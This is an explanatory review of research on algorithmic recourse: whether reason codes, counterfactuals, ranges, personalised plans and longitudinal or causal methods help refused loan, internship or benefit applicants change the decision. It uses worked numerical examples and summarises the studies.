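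About three-quarters of participants preferred the alternative to reason codes in every experiment. People who liked counterfactuals praised their exact numbers and said they made it easier to choose courses. Some who preferred reason codes found them less precise but more like advice that left them more choice. Participants stated their preference while looking at a résumé and the two explanations, without the timetable that had made one format slower to use. Similarly, a refused applicant who rates a letter as soon as she opens it may not yet have tried to fit the advice into her life.

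### Quicker or more certain

The semester averages cover only successful applications. They also leave out participants who never succeeded with one of the two explanations. For misaligned timetables, this excluded 18 of 100 people in Experiment 1 and 23 of 102 in Experiment 3. An explanation that led to many failures and a few quick successes would look good on this measure.

A rough calculation puts speed and success together. Suppose that the overall acceptance rates in Experiment 3 also applied to misaligned timetables. Then 100 applications would turn out roughly like this:

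| | Accepted after two semesters | Accepted after three | Rejected again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason codes | 46 | 26 | 28 |
| Two counterfactuals | 4 | 84 | 12 |

Reason codes are much better for a student who will lose her home in the third semester, while counterfactuals are better for one who can wait but would not get a third chance. Upadhyay and colleagues treat speed under a misaligned timetable as the most important outcome, arguing that no algorithm can take account of everything in a person's life. That may well be true, but a circumstance the algorithm misses need not conflict with its advice. The two conflicted here because the researchers designed the timetable that way. They describe the result as an existence proof, meaning it shows that a valid counterfactual can leave people worse off than a plain list of reasons, but not how often this happens.

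The people making the choices had also not been rejected themselves. An adviser working for a few cents has little reason to look beyond a ready-made plan, while a student facing eviction might search much harder for a quicker one. But the counsellors were shown the constraint as a timetable of courses in the same skills as the advice, and they only had to click on a course. A real applicant has to work out for herself how, say, childcare limits the extra shifts she can take, and then spend months carrying out the plan.

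### When a ranked list would do worse

The reason codes in the experiment were more useful than the ones lenders send. Upadhyay and colleagues ranked the skills by their true weights, so the list showed every student which skill earned the most points per course. Credit reason codes can rank something else. When the invented lender compared the applicant with people who narrowly passed, its list put debts first and left out income, even though $10,000 more income would earn her more points than $10,000 less debt. If she read the list as a ranking of what would raise her score most, she would overlook her best option.

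All four skills in the experiment could also improve. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, warn that many lenders choose which reasons to list using attribution methods, such as SHAP and LIME, that don't consider whether a person can change a factor or whether changing it would help. They call the result "reasons without recourse". In one of their examples, a model trained on a public credit dataset refuses a loan. The four factors with the largest SHAP scores include age, which the applicant can't change, and use of available credit, which wouldn't reverse the decision if changed on its own. Only monthly income and having multiple credit lines could have reversed it, and neither is on the list.

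Cheon and colleagues propose ranking factors by a responsiveness score, the share of possible changes to a factor alone that would lead to approval. In a made-up case, an applicant aged 24 has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores two-thirds. Adding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so that factor scores 1, while age scores 0.

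This score would not have helped the internship applicants. Two extra stars in algebra add 1.6 points, which is not enough, and no other skill adds more, so all four skills score 0. Cheon and colleagues recognise this possibility and suggest warning people when only a combination of changes will work. A ranking by weight is still useful then because it helps people put a combination together.

Reason codes also worked because the hiring rule added up points, so a student could make up for too little algebra with more calculus. Many official decisions work more like a checklist, where failing any one condition is enough for refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives an example from US public housing. A family has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a home it could live in, either of which bars it from admission. A language model asked to explain the refusal correctly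 cites the assets. But if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the housing authority will refuse it again because of the home.

Arunkumar V checked every possible combination of circumstances in seven rule systems, three for US benefits and four for software permissions. In six of the seven, when a refusal had several independent grounds, fixing just one correctly cited ground would not have changed the decision in 95% to 100% of cases. An applicant under rules like these needs the complete list of grounds, because even if she knows which is most important, she still has to fix the others.

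Organisations increasingly use language models to write such explanations, so Arunkumar V also tested 20 of them on refusals of this kind. The strongest commercial models cited enough for the person to change the outcome in 92% to 99% of cases, while the weakest model did so in 23%. Asking a model to list every rule that caused the refusal helped. The test measured only the text of the explanations, and no applicants took part.

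Under the public housing rules, 86% of the refusals with several grounds included something the applicant could not reasonably change. That is a share of the possible combinations of circumstances, not of real families, but it means that for some refused people the most helpful letter would tell them not to reapply.

### Counterfactuals with more room in them

*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared the usual point-based counterfactuals, which give an exact value for each factor, with region-based ones, which give a range. A point-based explanation might require an income of $854, and a region-based one an income between $412 and $1,013. The method used in the study guarantees approval to anyone who falls inside every range at once.

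The researchers trained a model on a public set of loan applications and showed its refusals to 252 online participants, who imagined they were the applicants. Each participant saw only one kind of counterfactual, presented as a table of numbers, a written sentence or a set of number lines. Twelve questions tested whether they understood which change was most likely to win approval, whether a new application would pass, and which detail of an approved application could most easily cause it to be refused again.

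| | Point-based | Region-based |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Confident predictions, out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

A participant who guessed every answer would have got about 4 right, so the point-based group did little better than chance. This is partly because the questions were easier to answer from ranges. An application inside all the ranges would be approved, but a single point doesn't show whether any other application would be. Many participants in the point-based group still judged applications by how close they were to the point, although a nearby application can be rejected and a distant one approved.

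Using written sentences or number lines had no detectable effect on understanding, but participants took 8.2 minutes to answer the questions with sentences and 6.0 minutes with number lines. They were also more satisfied with ranges than with points, so the type of explanation they preferred also helped them more, unlike in the internship experiments. But VanNostrand and colleagues measured understanding and did not ask participants to make a plan.

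Ranges would not have solved the timetable problem. A region built around the top row of the table of plans would be "at least two more stars in algebra and at least one in calculus". It covers four of the seven successful plans, and all four take three semesters when algebra starts late. No single region can include both the counterfactual and the quick plan, because its ranges would then also allow one star in algebra, one in calculus and none elsewhere, which adds only 1.3 points, and the student would fail. Unlike a region, which gives a person some leeway around one plan, a ranking can lead her to a different plan.

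About a quarter of participants (69 of 252) questioned the advice. Some of the counterfactuals involved earning less or asking for a bigger loan, and one participant wondered why a lender would want to give "more money while you make less". VanNostrand and colleagues point out that a lender can have a reason for this, such as making no profit on small loans. Without a stated reason, some participants suspected that the lender was predatory. A refused applicant might reasonably ignore such advice even though it would work.

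Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, propose asking applicants, before suggesting a plan, to mark the factors they cannot change and then rank or score the others by difficulty. They tested this on synthetic and real datasets, without human participants. Ruling factors out made the suggested plans less realistic and less likely to reverse the decision. Including preferences about difficulty did less harm, but the plans still sometimes relied on the least preferred changes.

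The internship example shows how ruling factors out can backfire. If the student marks algebra as something she can't change, no plan is left, because two courses each in calculus and statistics add only 1.6 points. She needs a way to say that she can fit in one algebra course but not two. The formula that Budde and colleagues use allows limits on how much a factor can change, but their proposed questions for applicants don't cover those limits.

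*Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) presents a chatbot, built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4-Turbo, that explains a prediction of heart disease risk. The chatbot generates counterfactuals that involve only factors a patient can change, turns them into step-by-step advice and offers alternatives if the user says a suggestion is impractical. Charts beside the chat compare the patient's measurements with healthy ranges.

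The 34 participants, most of them recruited through online heart disease groups, played patients whose records came from a dataset. Of these participants, 82% found out why the patient's risk was high, 94% how to lower it and 88% what a particular change would do. The 20 who had used chatbots before scored about 19% higher than the 14 novices. They also asked more follow-up questions, and 65% checked the advice against the charts, compared with 29% of the novices. The novices trusted the chatbot at least as much as the experienced users did, and several simply thanked it and agreed.

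Nobody in the study used the counterfactuals without the chatbot, so we can't tell from the completion rates whether the conversation helped. The difference between novices and people who had used chatbots before is easier to interpret, but with only 14 novices it is only suggestive, and the groups may also differ in other ways, such as age or education. The difference matters for reapplying because a chatbot can only work around a constraint that the user mentions. An applicant who accepts the first suggestion gets a single plan, as the counsellors did in Experiment 1, and it may not fit her timetable.

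## Whether loan applicants would carry out a suggested plan

The counsellors in the internship experiments chose courses for imaginary students, whereas a rejected loan applicant has to carry out a plan herself, perhaps over several years. The software that suggests plans assumes that she will prefer whichever one requires her to change least.

### How software picks the nearest plan

Recourse software takes an applicant's profile and a fixed decision rule, looks at the profiles that the rule would approve, and picks the one nearest to the applicant's own. The differences between the two profiles become the plan. Write x for the applicant's profile, x′ for another profile, h for the decision rule and d for the distance. The software then solves this problem:

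minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ for which h(x′) ≠ h(x)

The condition on the right means that the new profile must get the other decision. Researchers usually measure the distance in one of two ways:

- Sparsity is the number of features that differ between the profiles.
- Proximity is the total size of the differences. Since nobody can add dollars to years, the software divides each difference by the range of that feature, so that a move across the whole range counts as 1. A change of category, such as from renting a home to owning one, also counts as 1.

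Despite their names, both numbers are lower when the profiles are more alike.

Suppose the invented lender has three approved customers on file whose profiles could each serve as a plan for the applicant with $40,000 of income, $20,000 of debts and three years in her job. Incomes and debts on file each have a range of $100,000, and time in the job has a range of 20 years.

| Approved customer | Income | Debts | Years in the job | Points | Sparsity | Proximity |
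|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60,000 | $20,000 | 3 | 24 | 1 | 0.20 |
| B | $45,000 | $15,000 | 4 | 21.5 | 3 | 0.15 |
| C | $40,000 | $10,000 | 7 | 27 | 2 | 0.30 |

For customer B, the proximity is 5,000/100,000 + 5,000/100,000 + 1/20 = 0.15. Software that minimises sparsity would pick A and suggest that the applicant raise her income by half. Software that minimises proximity would pick B and suggest a small raise, a small repayment and another year in the job. Most people would probably find B easier, but neither sparsity nor proximity measures ease. Proximity counts a year in the job the same as $5,000 of income only because of the ranges in the lender's files.

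This approach is based on two beliefs. One is that people prefer simple explanations, so a plan with fewer changes will make more sense to them as an explanation of the refusal. The other is that smaller changes take less effort, so people will be more willing to make them.

### Five plans for a car loan

Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested both beliefs with 362 people in Japan who had jobs, wanted a car loan and had no existing loans. Participants imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income, and answered 16 questions about their real circumstances, including their education, job position, working hours, side jobs, best score on an English test and use of LinkedIn.

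The researchers told participants to wait two weeks for the review. They then each received a rejection and five plans that an AI system had supposedly generated. Each plan was a table with the person's current profile beside an "ideal profile", with the suggested changes in green.

Tominaga and colleagues drew the ideal profiles from 4,057 profiles of real people that they had collected in advance. For each participant, they looked for people who earned a third more than the participant. They picked the one with the fewest differences from the participant, the one with the smallest total difference and three at random, so that the plans ranged from a single change to more than ten. They ruled out impossible changes, such as losing a degree.

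Participants rated each plan on a seven-point scale for whether it was a reasonable explanation for the rejection, and again for whether they would carry it out to get the loan. After dropping 72 plans that included something a participant could not change, the researchers had 1,738 ratings. Their statistical model allowed for a curved relationship between distance and rating, and for some people giving higher ratings than others.

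Distance had no relation to whether people found a plan a reasonable explanation. This was true of both sparsity and proximity.

Willingness to act was highest for plans that required the smallest changes, fell as the changes grew, and levelled off beyond a threshold. The usual method of picking the nearest plan therefore seems sensible for an applicant whose profile is close to an approved one. If the nearest approved profile is far away, removing one change from a long list would hardly make her more willing to start. Tominaga and colleagues recommend that developers set a firm upper limit on the distance between an applicant's profile and the suggested one.

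### Suspicion of small changes

Participants' written comments suggest why closer plans were no more convincing as explanations. Some people whose profile almost matched the ideal one doubted that such a small difference could have been the reason they were refused the loan. One participant, whose plan was to telework for two to four hours a day instead of up to two, wrote "Almost same" and gave the lowest possible rating. Another, whose plan changed only their education, from junior college to university, wrote "That's it?" and gave a 2.

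Participants whose plans listed many changes often blamed themselves. One, an ordinary employee, was shown an ideal profile that belonged to a company president and differed from their own in ten ways. This participant wrote "The career is too different" and rated the plan 7 as an explanation.

Other research suggests that simpler explanations are not always better. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, people rated the complexity of 30 counterfactuals from "too simple" to "too complex". Dissatisfaction was more common at both ends of the scale. The paper also cites a psychological study in which people preferred explanations of everyday events that combined several causes to ones that named only one.

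Participants liked small changes as tasks, even though such changes had looked suspicious as reasons for the decision. One who needed a year or so more with the same employer wrote "All I have to do is wait a little", and another, whose plan was to take the English test and get any score up to 400, felt able to "tackle it right now". An applicant can find a plan easy and still think it has nothing to do with why the lender refused her. A counterfactual that a lender sends as both reason and plan may therefore work as only one of them.

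In this study, the participants who doubted the plans were right. The imaginary lender rejected any loan of more than a quarter of the applicant's annual income, a rule the researchers never disclosed. Every participant had asked for a third, so all were rejected. The researchers also left income out of the profiles, because otherwise every plan would have included earning more and they wanted to test a variety of changes. The plans therefore listed other ways in which people with higher incomes happened to differ from the participant, such as two more hours of telework, which would not have got anyone the loan. No plan suggested asking for a quarter less, which would have worked.

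Because the study used an invented reason, it can't show how people react when a small change really would have altered the outcome. Any lender with a cut-off refuses some applicants who only just miss it, and a truthful letter to them would also describe a small change. They might be just as suspicious, but the lender, unlike Tominaga and colleagues, could show them their score beside the pass mark.

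The ratings also measure only stated willingness. Participants earned 100 yen, had no loan at stake and never had to carry out a plan. They did judge changes to their own lives, unlike participants in most studies of this kind, and the two-week wait made the refusal more realistic. But if intentions predict behaviour less well for harder goals, as the health studies suggest, the ratings probably overstate how many people would follow the plans, and more so for long plans than for short ones.

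One response to these problems is to change the distance measure. Ito, Tominaga and Kurashima (2025), in *Evaluation Functions of Algorithmic Recourse Incorporating Feature Selection*, propose one that selects features by their relevance to the decision criteria, which might have kept telework out of a plan for a loan that depended on income.

### The first reaction to a refusal

In the earlier car loan study, people saw the decision and the plans together. The Japanese-language paper *AIの判定に対する初期の受容態度がアルゴリズミック・リコースにおけるユーザ認識に及ぼす影響* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2026) examined whether people's attitude to the decision before they saw any plan affected what they thought of the plan. The experiment had 534 participants and also used a car loan application.

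Participants who did not accept the AI's decision at first found the plans less reasonable and feasible, and were more negative about the decision at the end. Some later accepted it, and their comments suggest that this happened when they felt the plan made the lender's criteria clear or gave them something they could realistically do.

The researchers did not assign people their first reactions, so part of the pattern may come from sceptical people rating everything low. Still, a lender should not assume that someone who thinks the refusal was wrong will read a helpful plan with an open mind.

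Acceptance is also not always the right outcome. An applicant who knows that her file still lists a loan she has repaid has good reason to reject both the decision and the plan, and a letter that persuaded her to accept them would make her less likely to contest the mistake.

### Steps as well as targets

A participant in the car loan study might learn that the ideal profile belonged to a section chief, but not how to become one. Directive explanations are meant to name the steps a person would need to take.

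Singh and colleagues found that when people compared explanations in pairs, they judged directives more actionable than counterfactuals, and both more actionable than prototypes, which describe a typical person who got the other decision. The order was the same when the decision concerned an employee who was likely to resign. On most questions of the actionability questionnaire, however, people scored directives and counterfactuals alike.

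In the lending scenario, questionnaire respondents rated directives higher than counterfactuals for helping people break an action into steps and understand the reasons for the decision. In the resignation scenario, ratings differed only for help with breaking an action into steps.

The scores may have been so close because most people already know how to improve a credit score. One participant commented that counterfactuals might not name specific actions, but that the average person could be expected to know what to do. The Sallie Mae survey supports this, since nearly everyone who answered knew that paying bills on time helps. If this explanation is right, directives should be most useful where the steps are not common knowledge, for example when a lender scores applicants on data they have never thought about.

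A plan that names specific steps can also more easily include ones the applicant can't take. Advice to "take on paid overtime" doesn't help someone whose employer offers no overtime or who has to collect her children at five. A counterfactual such as "earn $10,000 more" leaves her free to look for another way to earn the money.

### Applicants who adjust their own plans

Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, propose that actionability is a primary need of people affected by AI-based decisions. But a lender can't tell from its files whether an applicant could get a raise or would mind borrowing less. In the car loan study, individual differences helped explain ratings of both reasonableness and willingness. Several research groups have therefore built tools that let applicants say what they can change.

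*GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) describes one such tool and a study of how people used it. The tool works with a type of model that adds up a score for each factor and for some pairs of factors, much as the invented lender adds up points. It can therefore quickly find the easiest combination of changes that would bring the total over the cut-off.

The user first sees five standard plans. She can then mark each factor on a scale from very easy to impossible to change, set an acceptable range for it, and limit how many factors a plan may change. The tool generates new plans that match these settings. The student from the internship experiments could have used a range to say that she could fit in one algebra course but not two.

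The researchers trained a model on records from LendingClub, an American online lender, and recruited 50 online workers, 41 of whom passed a quiz on how the tool worked. Each chose a rejected applicant they felt comfortable pretending to be, and used the tool until they found at least one plan that satisfied them. This took 8 minutes and 38 seconds on average.

Of the 41, 33 chose plans that reflected preferences they had set, and 8 chose standard ones. The typical participant went through three rounds of five plans. Chosen plans changed about two factors on average. The most common changes were to the loan amount (26% of changes), the FICO score (19%) and credit utilisation, the share of available credit in use (11%). No chosen plan changed the number of past bankruptcies or the length of employment.

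Borrowing less is popular, perhaps because people can do it immediately. It was also the change that would have worked in the car loan study. Applicants can raise their FICO scores, however, only by doing something else first.

People disagreed sharply about which changes were easy. Among the chosen plans, six came from settings in which changing the loan amount was "very easy" and nine from settings in which it was "impossible". A lender that guessed which changes an applicant would find easy would often be wrong.

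Seven participants also reported plans that made no sense to them, and one thought a plan to borrow an extra $13 "seemed like a bug". Wang and colleagues had not forced the model to treat more income or a smaller loan as always better, so it had learned some odd patterns from the data. The "bug" comment resembles "That's it?" from the car loan study, but here the tiny change would have reversed the model's decision.

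The 33 to 8 split is weaker evidence for personalisation than it looks. Participants had just watched a tutorial on the controls, and the study had no comparison group without them. Anyone unhappy with the first five plans had to use the controls or settle for one of those five. The split therefore shows that most people wanted a different plan, but not whether ten more standard plans would have satisfied them equally well.

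### Where personalisation made little difference

*Understanding the User Perception and Experience of Interactive Algorithmic Recourse Customization (2024)* compares plans made with and without user control. Thirty participants, mostly men in their twenties from one institution, played rejected loan applicants with four versions of a tool. The first offered plans without taking any input. The second let people set limits, such as fixing a factor or giving it a range. The third let them weight factors by difficulty, and the fourth offered both limits and weights. People could ask for new plans up to five times.

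Participants found plans that were more actionable and satisfying when they had some control than when they had none. Ratings did not differ significantly between setting limits, setting weights and doing both, and people found a useful plan in 92%, 90% and 95% of attempts respectively.

Weights took more effort and caused more frustration than limits, because people could not tell what the weights did. One participant gave a factor a weight of 10, and the tool changed that factor anyway.

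Even the advantage over no control may have come from some people needing more plans to choose from. The tool showed up to three plans at a time, so a participant with controls could see as many as 15, while one without them saw only what the tool first offered. One participant remarked that the lack of interaction would matter less if the tool showed every possible proposal.

Software can also learn a person's preferences by asking questions. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation (2022)* reports that a handful of questions was enough to produce plans that took much less effort and were more reliable than those from methods that ignore preferences. The paper tested the algorithm and acknowledges that an evaluation with real users was still missing. According to the paper, that evaluation would need a realistic situation in which people felt that a machine had treated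 them unfairly in a decision about their own lives.

*Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot study in which 12 university students, playing characters who needed a loan, used both a guided tool of this kind and one for free exploration modelled on GAM Coach. Their ratings of the two tools did not differ significantly on any of six scales, including efficiency and attractiveness, but a study of 12 people could have detected only a very large difference. In their comments, students described the guided tool as quicker and the exploratory one as more exciting. One thought the guided tool might be more interesting to somebody who wanted a loan in real life.

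*Personalizing explanations in AI-based decisions* (Uth, Niemitz and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when an explanation matches or goes against a person's stated preferences. Budde and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that study, say recent psychological research suggests that asking people to rank their preferences is a low-effort way to improve their satisfaction and trust. Satisfaction and trust don't measure whether people would carry out the plan.

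Rankings that people give before seeing any plans may also be unreliable, because people don't always know their preferences until they have seen some. In GAM Coach, 88% of those who set an acceptable range for a factor immediately changed it, which Wang and colleagues attribute to people learning how the controls worked. Participants set a preference for about half of the factors after trying out different values for them, and for 14% of the other factors.

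When applicants rule out changing certain factors, there may also be no good plan to offer them. In the simulations by Budde and colleagues described in the previous section, ruling factors out made plans less realistic and less likely to succeed. The size of this effect depends on how many factors applicants can still change. One set of simulated loan applicants could change four factors, namely income, savings, loan duration and loan amount. The researchers compared an exact search, which considered only realistic profiles, with a faster method that uses a neural network.

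| Factors the applicant can change | Exact search: plan wins approval | Fast method: plan wins approval | Fast method: resulting profile is realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

"Realistic" here means that the applicant's new combination of circumstances is at least as likely, given the data, as her old one. A change can meet this definition without being one that people actually make. Testing whether they make it requires records of the same people over time.

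The fast method still produced plans for applicants with few options, but most of those plans led to unlikely combinations of circumstances. The exact search found a realistic plan for only about one in five applicants who could change a single factor. Telling the rest in a letter that no plan fits their limits would serve them better, because they could then try another lender or stop applying.

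## What records of earlier applicants show about which changes work

A lender with ten years of records will have some applicants who were refused and later applied again. Each has two profiles and two decisions on file, and the difference between the profiles is a change that a real person made. The lender could use these files to advise other refused applicants, by suggesting changes that similar people made before they were approved. The approved profile nearest to a refused applicant's usually belongs to someone else, so the difference between the two may not be a change anyone has made.

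Advice about which changes work requires records of the same people at two or more points in time (longitudinal data). For each application, the records should include the features the lender's model used and the decision. They should also show what advice each person received and include people who never applied again.

Records of earlier applicants are hard to get. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* notes that banks usually keep their records of people reapplying for loans private. The paper suggests extending to other sectors a provision of the EU's Digital Services Act that lets vetted researchers use data from large online platforms. Researchers have instead used hospital records, simulated careers and credit files with computer-generated follow-ups.

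### Scoring a suggestion against changes people have made

Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, propose a way to check a counterfactual against such records. They take each earlier person's profile at two dates and subtract the first from the second, which produces a list of observed changes. A counterfactual also describes a change, from the applicant's profile x to a suggested profile x′. Its score is the average gap between that change and the s most similar changes on the list:

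L = (1/s) × Σ ‖(x′ − x) − Dᵢ‖

Here Dᵢ is the change that earlier person i made, and the sum runs over the s people whose changes come closest to the suggestion. A low score means people have made similar changes before. Averaging over several people prevents one unusual case from making odd advice look normal. The calculation also divides each feature by how much it typically varies between the two dates, so changing a feature that rarely changes raises the score a lot.

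Suppose the invented lender has files on three earlier applicants, each covering one year. To keep the arithmetic simple, $5,000 of income, $5,000 of debt and one year in the job each count as one unit.

| Earlier applicant | Change in income | Change in debts | Change in years in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +$5,000 | 0 | +1 |
| B | +$5,000 | −$5,000 | +1 |
| C, who changed jobs | +$10,000 | 0 | −3 |

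The refused applicant could reach exactly 20 points either by earning $10,000 more with nothing else changing, or by getting a $5,000 raise and staying another year. The two suggestions tie on proximity, at 0.10, but the first is sparser because it changes only one feature. With s set to 2, however, the first scores 2.5, because it is 2 away from A's change and 3 away from both B's and C's. The second scores 0.5, because it matches A's change exactly and is 1 away from B's.

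The first suggestion scores poorly because nobody in the records earned more without also spending more time in their job. Asemota and Hooker note that advice to both change profession and lengthen one's tenure in the current job also scores poorly.

They first used the score to grade standard counterfactuals. They trained a model on hospital records to predict, from measurements at admission, whether a patient would develop acute respiratory failure within four hours. They compiled the list of observed changes using measurements taken four hours later. DiCE, a widely used program, then generated ten counterfactuals for each of 229 patients the model had flagged.

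When DiCE could alter any of the 1,350 features, it altered about 30 per counterfactual. About half of the counterfactuals changed something the researchers regard as fixed, such as the patient's religion or hospital ward. Higher scores meant less plausible counterfactuals, and 74% scored so high that they must have changed a feature that had not changed for any patient on record. Asemota and Hooker called a counterfactual plausible if it scored lower than a change seen once in the data. Fewer than a third of patients got any plausible counterfactuals.

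Restricting DiCE to 20 features derived from vital signs made every counterfactual plausible, but it then found them for only 120 of the 229 patients. The same conflict came up when simulated loan applicants ruled out changing some factors.

A feature that stays constant over four hours in hospital may well change over a year, and patients don't choose their vital signs. A lender's records would cover longer periods and include some things applicants can choose, so the 74% is better evidence of DiCE's tendency to change whatever it can than of how loan advice would score.

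Asemota and Hooker next used the score to generate counterfactuals. Their program starts with random profiles that have the desired outcome, keeps the better half, mixes features from pairs of those, and repeats until the best profile stops improving. The standard version ranks profiles by proximity and sparsity, and the longitudinal version ranks them by proximity and the new score. They tested both on a public dataset of American workers, looking for changes that would raise a person's predicted income above $30,000 or $50,000.

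That dataset covers each worker only once, so the researchers simulated the follow-up. They let some people swap careers with others of the same education level, let some gain a qualification first, and made everyone one to ten years older.

| | $30,000, standard | $30,000, longitudinal | $50,000, standard | $50,000, longitudinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals that reach the target | 96% | 90% | 93% | 53% |
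| People with no counterfactual that reaches it | 0% | 3% | 2% | 22% |
| Counterfactuals that change a fixed trait | 73% | 0% | 84% | 0% |

One person in the data was a single Black woman of 33 in a federal government job. The standard program's top suggestions for reaching $50,000 included becoming white and married, or married and from Scotland, and it would have counted these as two ways for her to succeed. The longitudinal program suggested a job in transport, but the model still predicted an income below $50,000. The model had learned that women and Black people in the data earned less, which left her no realistic way to get a prediction of $50,000 or more.

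The zeros in the bottom row are partly due to the simulation's design. The researchers treated marital status as fixed, and nobody in the simulation married or divorced. A score based on records can reflect only the changes that those records contain.

Nobody in either test received any advice, and Asemota and Hooker acknowledge that records of change do not show which changes people made on purpose. The score also leaves out the second decision. An applicant could copy a common change and still be refused, so a lender that wants to know which changes work also has to look at that decision.

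### One student, two exams

In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) explain why the second decision is harder to predict than it seems. In their example, a student skips the teaching assistants' office hours and fails an exam. The university advises the student to attend the office hours and retake the exam two weeks later.

Earlier causal methods ask what the student would have scored on the first exam after attending office hours. But the student will take the second exam after a different fortnight, with the same ability but perhaps more sleep or more stress. Plečko and colleagues use this rule for the score:

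score = office hours (1 if attended, 0 if not) + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

The pass mark is 1. Ability, stress and sleep each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the student scored 0 without office hours. If nothing else changes, attending adds 1 point and the student is certain to pass. If ability stays the same but sleep and stress take new random values, a student who attends has only a 50% chance of passing.

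A student who ignores the advice might also pass the retake. Under the same rule, the chance of that is about 29%, so going to office hours raises the chance of passing by about 21 percentage points. A university that credited its advice for every student who went to office hours and then passed would estimate an effect more than twice the true size. Lenders face the same problem, because some refused applicants would get a loan on the second try regardless of the advice in their letter.

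Plečko and colleagues use the term "recourse data" for paired records of the same people before and after they act on a recommendation. Analysts need such pairs to see how far a person's first result carries over to the second. An analyst who has only records from a single date, however many, must try several assumed degrees of carry-over and check how much the answer changes.

Paired records of first and second attempts can also show whether conditions changed in between. Predicting from first attempts alone assumes that the changeable part of a person's circumstances varies in the same way both times, which the researchers call post-recourse stability. If retakers were typically one standard deviation more stressed and slept one standard deviation worse, the student's chance of passing after office hours would be about 14% instead of 50%. The university could not discover this from the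 scores of students who had attended office hours before their first exam. Stability can also fail in the student's favour, for example when people do better on a standardised test simply because they have taken it before.

Plečko and colleagues had no real pairs of first and second attempts, so they used a public dataset of 10,459 applicants for home equity credit and generated the second attempts by computer. With 5,000 ordinary records and 500 pairs, their statistical test could usually detect that the second attempts followed a different pattern. Another method does not rely on the stability assumption, but it needs many more pairs.

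### The applicants who never come back

A lender has paired records only for people who reapplied, and they may be a small and unusual share of those it advised. Suppose a lender sends advice to 100 refused applicants. Forty act on it, 30 of those reapply, and the lender approves 24.

| Group | People | Share who got the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Received advice | 100 | 24% |
| Acted on it | 40 | 60% |
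| Acted and reapplied | 30 | 80% |

The lender has complete before-and-after records for only 30 people. From these, it could truthfully write that it approved 80% of the people who followed its advice and reapplied. A new applicant might read this as her own chance of success, but only 24% of the people in her position got a loan.

The lender doesn't know why the others stayed away. Some of the 60 who did nothing may have lacked the money or time, and others may have borrowed elsewhere. Of the ten who acted but did not reapply, some may have found a cheaper loan elsewhere because of the improvement, a success the lender would not see. Others may have expected another refusal. Economists call people who stop applying for this reason scarred borrowers.

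If all 100 had acted and reapplied, at least 24 would have got the loan, and as many as 94 might have, since only six are known to have tried and failed. More applicants of the same kind would not narrow that range.

Narrowing the uncertainty about which changes work requires an assumption about who acts. The methods of Plečko and colleagues can handle cases where only some applicants act, if the chance of acting depends only on information in the file and every kind of applicant has some chance of acting and some chance of not acting. The lender can then give more weight to the kinds of applicants who are underrepresented among those who returned.

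Suppose half of the 100 had savings and half did not. Of those with savings, 24 reapplied and 21 got the loan (87.5%). Of those without, six reapplied and three got it (50%). Because the two groups were the same size, the lender's estimate for everyone it advised is the average of the two rates, about 69% instead of 80%.

The correction fails if people act for reasons that aren't in the file. The six who reapplied without savings may have had relatives who could help with the bills, which would make both acting and getting approved easier. In that case, they are a poor guide to the other 44. The correction also fails if no one in some group ever acts, because then there is nobody to give more weight to. Someone might also act because she expects a promotion, so what happens later affects who is in the data. Plečko and colleagues leave cases with such hidden causes to future work.

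A lender that only wants to know whether its advice helps can avoid these assumptions with a randomized trial. The lender would compare all 100 advised applicants with 100 similar ones who got an ordinary refusal letter. If 15 of the second group eventually got a loan from the lender, the advice produced nine more loans per 100 letters. The Sallie Mae trial measured the effect of its emails this way.

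### How long advice stays valid

Changes that worked for earlier applicants may not work for later ones. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* simulates people carrying out a plan while their circumstances drift. In its loan dataset, applicants could change their income and savings, and simulated income trended up or down with seasonal swings. The lender's model stayed the same throughout. The table shows the share of plans that won approval at different steps of the simulation. These steps do not correspond to any number of months.

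| Time of action | Six versions of existing methods | Method that forecasts the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Step 50 | 78–92% | 82% |
| Step 60 | 39–65% | 89% |
| Step 100 | 7–39% | 72% |

The forecasting method did better because its plans included income, the factor that was changing over time, while the other methods left it out. Its results varied a great deal from run to run, and it depends on a good forecast. On the income dataset, advice from most existing methods still worked for 78% to 97% of people at step 100, so how quickly advice stops working depends heavily on the setting.

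Giving people a new plan when the old one expires doesn't fully solve the problem, because the new plan takes time too. In the paper's example, a woman who needs a degree to qualify could finish it and then learn that she now needs a higher income. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, argues that software should count the time a plan takes as part of the effort it requires, and that ignoring time can widen inequalities for disadvantaged groups.

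Advice can also stop working because other people improve, as when the invented lender raised its cut-off. In *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025) look for advice that still works when applicants compete for a fixed number of places.

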